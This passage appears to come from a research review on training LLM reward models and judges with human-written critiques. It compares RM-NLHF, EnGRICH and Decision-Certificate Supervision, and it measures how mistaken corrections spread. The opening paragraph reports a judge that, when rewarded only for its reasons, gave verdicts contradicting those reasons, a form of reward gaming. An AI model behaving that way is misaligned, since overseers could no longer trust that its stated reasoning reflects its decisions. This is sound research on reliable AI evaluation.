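Better critiques lead to better verdicts only if the judge uses them, which it doesn't always do. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the two training methods raised verdict accuracy almost identically on the training data, but the quality of the reasons diverged. A judge can therefore learn to pick the right answer without learning to explain why. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict discourages this, because good reasons with a wrong verdict earn nothing.

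Critiques did affect verdicts in an older experiment. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score an answer after reading it with a critique written by a language model. With 5,000 training pairs, a reward model built on a small base model was right on 55% of reasoning comparisons without critiques, 75% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and 43% with critiques from a much weaker model.

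A stronger starting model, already trained on many preferences, was 90% accurate on the same comparisons without critiques, 87% with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques and 75% with the weak model's. A reward model that relies on critiques can therefore repeat their mistakes, and even good critiques may not help if it can already judge the answers well.

Ye and colleagues trained a new reward model for each source of critiques, so they did not show what happens when someone changes the critique given to a finished model. To test this directly, researchers would need to edit one claim in the critique, keep both answers the same and record whether the verdict changes. The experiments with edited criteria described earlier come closer to such a test than the studies of training on critiques do.

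### Rewarding similarity to a human critique

A developer could ask another model whether each critique is sound and reward the judge accordingly. Wang and colleagues tried this on 49 critiques they had labelled themselves, and GPT-5-mini was right about only 49% of them. Its accuracy rose to 86% when it instead compared each critique's main arguments with those of a human critique of the same pair. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. The sample is small, but the human critiques seem to have supplied information the checking models lacked.

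Their method, Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback (RM-NLHF), uses this similarity as a bonus:

reward = 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict, and 1 + λ for a right verdict whose critique is similar enough to the human one

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and "similar enough" means a similarity above 0.5. A badly formatted judgment gets a reward of −1. A judgment with the wrong verdict gets no bonus, however good its critique is.

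Few datasets contain human critiques. When the researchers gave the bonus on pairs that had them and rewarded only verdicts on the rest, the judge did worse than if they had ignored the critiques. They attribute this to conflicting rewards, since a good critique increased the reward on one dataset but not on another.

They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the request, the two answers and the judge's critique. It learns from pairs with human critiques and supplies the bonus on pairs without them. MetaRM needs continual retraining because the judge's critiques change as the judge learns. When it was trained only at the start, it became less and less accurate.

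A written correction can spread this way. Suppose a person writes in a critique that antibiotics don't act on the influenza virus. The judge then gets a higher reward for making the same point about that pair, and the critique also helps train MetaRM to recognise good critiques of medical answers. MetaRM may then reward the judge for spotting a useless treatment in answers that no person has criticised.

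The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but their seven individual scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The critiques also became less formulaic, using 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 after training on verdicts alone. Words such as "incorrect" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer.

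A language model trained on the new judge's rewards won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons against one trained on the verdict-only judge's rewards. The gain in the judge's own accuracy may be less dependable. When Li and colleagues tested RM-NLHF on two other base models, it did 0.3 points better than verdict-only training on one and 0.2 points worse on the other.

### From a critique to a list of key points

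EnGRICH, the method of Li and colleagues, distinguishes false claims from omissions, which a single similarity score cannot do. It uses 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000, all from HelpSteer3, have a human critique. The other 48,000 have only a verdict and cover subjects such as code, mathematics, safety and creative writing.

A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each of the 12,000 human critiques into a list of key points that a good critique of that pair of answers should make. A smaller model, the list generator, learns to write such a list from the request and the two answers alone. A third model, the checker, learns to compare a critique with a list and label each key point as matched, missing or incorrect.

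For the influenza question, suppose the generator lists five key points:

- B recommends antibiotics for a viral infection.
- A explains that antibiotics do not act on viruses.
- A suggests something else to do.
- The two answers are about equally complete.
- B is more encouraging.

The judge's critique makes the last three points correctly, describes B's treatment as sound, and never mentions A's explanation. That gives three matches (m = 3), one missing point (u = 1) and one incorrect point (e = 1). The score combines precision, the share of the points addressed that are correct, with recall, the share of the whole list that the critique gets right:

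precision = m / (m + e) = 3/4 = 0.75
recall = m / (m + u + e) = 3/5 = 0.60
Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e) = 6/9 = 0.67

Different edits also raise the score by different amounts. Adding the missing explanation raises it to 0.80, deleting the false claim raises it to 0.75 because an incorrect point becomes a missing one, and replacing the false claim with the truth raises it to 0.89. But an invented complaint about something outside the list doesn't lower the score, so the formula does not directly discourage the false and petty complaints that contractors often deleted from CriticGPT's reviews.

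During training, a critique earns 1 + λ × Keypoint-F1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Keypoint-F1 term helps most when every attempt at a pair reaches the right verdict. If the reward depended only on the verdict, those attempts would all earn the group's average, and training would not favour any of them. With the term included, if λ is 0.5 and two critiques have Keypoint-F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.3, they earn 1.45 and 1.15, so training favours the better one.

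When every attempt reaches the wrong verdict, the program picks one and has the judge redo it using the list of key points and the checker's labels, but not the right verdict. If the new attempt gets the verdict right, it replaces the failed one. Training treats the new attempt as if the judge had seen only the request and the answers, so that the judge learns to reach the same result without help. This automates the earlier repair of the influenza critique.

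### How the list reaches pairs without critiques

The list generator first learned only from HelpSteer3, so it could write poor lists for the 48,000 pairs. Li and colleagues therefore keep training it alongside the judge. A list earns a higher reward if critiques with right verdicts score better against it than critiques with wrong ones. For pairs with human critiques, the list must also rank critiques that share a verdict in the same order as the human-derived list does.

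This lets the lists adapt to new subjects, but a key point can pass the first test only because it fits the recorded verdict. If raters often chose the more agreeable answer, "B supports the user's plan" could become a key point even when the plan is bad. The method would then spread the raters' bias along with their corrections.

The table compares the full method with verdict-only training on the same 60,000 pairs. Each figure is the percentage of correct verdicts. The two base models are Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

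| Benchmark | Qwen, verdicts only | Qwen, EnGRICH | Gemma, verdicts only | Gemma, EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| RM-Bench | 73.8 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| SCAN-HPD | 74.6 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 |
| HREF | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| LitBench | 63.3 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| WQ-Arena | 56.1 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
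| Average | 65.9 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 |

The gains are modest but appear on every benchmark, even though all the human critiques came from HelpSteer3. Most of the gains are larger on the other six benchmarks than on HelpSteer3. Training the judge only to imitate the human critiques was much less effective and lowered Qwen's score from 62.9% to 61.4%.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time from the Gemma version to find out which ones matter. The averages below are calculated from their scores on the seven benchmarks. As before, a critique counts as flawed if it did not match the human one closely enough.

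| Version | Average accuracy | Right verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No second attempt after failures | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No reward for key points | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Key points used only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| List generator not trained further | 66.7% | 23.0% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether a correction can spread. When the method used key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, average accuracy was the same as with verdict-only training. Accuracy was 1.4 points higher on HelpSteer3 but lower on five of the other six benchmarks. Nearly all of the average gain therefore depended on extending the key points to pairs without human critiques.

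That extension also had to adapt to the new material. With a list generator trained only on the human critiques, average accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with verdict-only training. Training on one set of critiques can evidently reduce accuracy when the generator is applied unchanged to different tasks. The main results have no margins of error, so the difference could be partly chance, but it fits what Wang and colleagues saw when they mixed pairs with and without a bonus.

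Li and colleagues also compared training with zero, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques, keeping the same 60,000 pairs and verdicts. The model's verdicts and critiques both improved with more human critiques, and the smaller sets already gave some of the benefit. The gain from smaller sets matters because a critique can take a person most of an hour to write.

The improvement carried over to training a small language model with each judge for 100 steps. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with the EnGRICH judge but fell from 84.8% to 83.7% with the verdict-only judge.

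### Checking a critique without a human one

A critique can be sound without resembling the one a person wrote. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method called Decision-Certificate Supervision to check critiques without comparing them with human-written ones. The method breaks a critique into separate claims and scores the critique from 0 to 1 on three qualities.

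Soundness depends on whether the answers support each claim and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it relies on. If the critique falsely claims that answer B is accurate and concludes that B is therefore safe to follow, the false claim also lowers the conclusion's score.

To measure coverage, a language model that hasn't seen the critique first lists up to six issues that matter to the comparison. The program then matches each issue with at most one claim, so a vague remark can't count for several issues. An unsupported claim earns little credit even if it concerns the right issue.

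Decision support measures whether the verdict follows from what the critique establishes. The program converts the critique into a score for each criterion, from −1 if B is better to 1 if A is better, and takes a weighted sum. For general requests, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If the critique omits a criterion, the program assigns it the value least favorable to the verdict.

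Suppose the corrected influenza critique establishes that A is more accurate and that the answers are equally complete, then picks A. It doesn't mention instructions or clarity, so the program assumes that B wins on both:

0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.30 − 0.15 = −0.15

The verdict could still change. If the critique adds that both answers follow the instructions equally well, the sum rises to +0.15, and A wins even if B is clearer. The program rescales these sums to support scores of 0.425 and 0.575.

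Checking a written critique in this way brings back the attribute weights, which may be wrong. Suppose the critique correctly describes A as more accurate, B as more complete and clearer, and the two as equal at following instructions. The weighted sum is 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15 = −0.10, so the check counts against a verdict for A, even if B's inaccuracy is a dangerous medical error. Someone would then have to correct the weight for correctness as well as the critique's wording.

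The overall quality score is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.42 and the ordinary average is 0.60.

Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each of about 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons and built 8,000 training pairs, each with a better and a worse judgment. In about 3,000 of these pairs, both judgments had the right verdict and differed only in the quality of the critique. The table compares the trained judges with versions trained on the same data using only verdicts. In the JudgeBench figures, a comparison counts as correct only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders.

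| Base model | RM-Bench, verdicts only | RM-Bench, full method | JudgeBench, verdicts only | JudgeBench, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 67.0% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

These gains are about as large as those from EnGRICH, although the two studies used different models and data. The critiques improved too. Conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3% of reasons, while unsupported claims that an answer was more correct fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%. The critiques also matched human reasons more closely, scoring 0.26 instead of 0.21, even though training had used no human critiques.

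The researchers then edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change something that mattered to the comparison. After training, the Llama judge's critique reflected the change 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%. The critiques therefore follow the answers more closely, but this doesn't show that the verdict follows the critique, because the judge also receives the edited answer. Sun and colleagues caution that their results don't establish whether critiques reflect how the judge decides.

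The method could reduce the need for human critiques, but it relies on language models to find the important issues and check the claims, so it will miss any mistake that both those models and the judge make.

### The cost of a bad correction

Training spreads mistaken corrections in the same way as good ones. The clearest measurement of this comes from *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied video captioning. A model drafted a detailed caption, and a trained expert explained in a written critique what was wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model rewrote the caption using the critique, and the expert revised the critique until the new caption was right. A second expert then checked the result and corrected any remaining errors.

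This produced about 20,000 sets, each containing a draft caption, a critique and a final caption. The researchers kept 5,000 sets for testing. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write captions, write critiques and judge whether a caption was accurate. As a reward model, it was correct when it scored the final caption above the draft. Guessing would be correct half the time.

They then repeated the training with worse critiques. For three versions, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the experts' critiques in a specific way. If an expert had written that a man is wearing black, not white, Gemini could change "black" to "blue", or leave only the remark that he is not wearing white.

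| Critiques used in training | Accuracy as a reward model |
|---|---|
| Experts' critiques, after the second check | 89.8% |
| Experts' critiques, before the second check | 73.1% |
| Fix removed | 67.2% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% |
| A needed correction removed | 56.6% |
| A false point put in | 47.1% |

False points did more damage than omissions and reduced the reward model's accuracy to about chance. EnGRICH's formula likewise penalises an incorrect key point more than a missing one. The damage from false points is a concern for edited critiques in general, because people who start from a model's draft leave some of its false claims in, as they did with CriticGPT's reviews.

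However, the damaged critiques are worse than ordinary human error would make them. The researchers describe altering the whole set, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if one critique in twenty is wrong. The critiques before the second check are a more realistic example. The people who wrote them were among the 3% of applicants selected through six exams, and had then trained for a month. The second check still raised the reward model's accuracy by 16.7 points.

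Captioning may also exaggerate the effect. In this workflow, the model rewrites the caption based on the critique, so a false critique can also produce a false example of a good caption. False critiques may be less harmful in ordinary reward modelling, because the two answers being compared stay the same and the recorded verdict can still be right. But they may be harder to find, since checking a claim about antibiotics takes medical knowledge, while a reviewer can check the colour of a man's clothes by watching the video again.

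### From critiques of answers to edits of critiques

None of these studies trained a reward model on people's edits to its own critiques and then counted the side effects. The human critiques in HelpSteer3 are comments on two answers, not corrections of something a reward model had written. The second check in the captioning study comes closest, since experts corrected existing critiques and training on the corrected versions worked much better. But people had written the original critiques, which were about captions.

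A reward model could learn more efficiently from edits than from separate critiques, because each edit marks the claim that was wrong. If a person replaces "B is accurate" with a statement about antibiotics, the two versions form a training pair that differs only in that claim. Decision-Certificate Supervision already trains on pairs of critiques with the same verdict, and a developer could use edited pairs similarly.

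But a method that learns from the edited critique would treat every unchanged sentence as correct, and the code-review experiments showed that people rarely add what a draft leaves out. A list of key points taken from edited critiques would tend to omit whatever the original judge overlooked. Training on that list could make the omissions harder to correct, since a critique with the same omissions would get full marks.

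The published results don't show how many right verdicts training turned into wrong ones, because overall accuracy combines repairs and side effects. EnGRICH's average gain of 2.9 points on Gemma could mean 29 repairs and no new mistakes in every 1,000 comparisons, or 129 repairs and 100 new mistakes. Detailed scores do reveal some losses. The Llama judge trained with Decision-Certificate Supervision scored higher than the verdict-only version on JudgeBench overall, but lower on reasoning (40.8% versus 42.9%) and mathematics (51.8% versus 53.6%). To count side effects, researchers would have to compare the two judges' verdicts pair by pair, as one can when changing an attribute weight.
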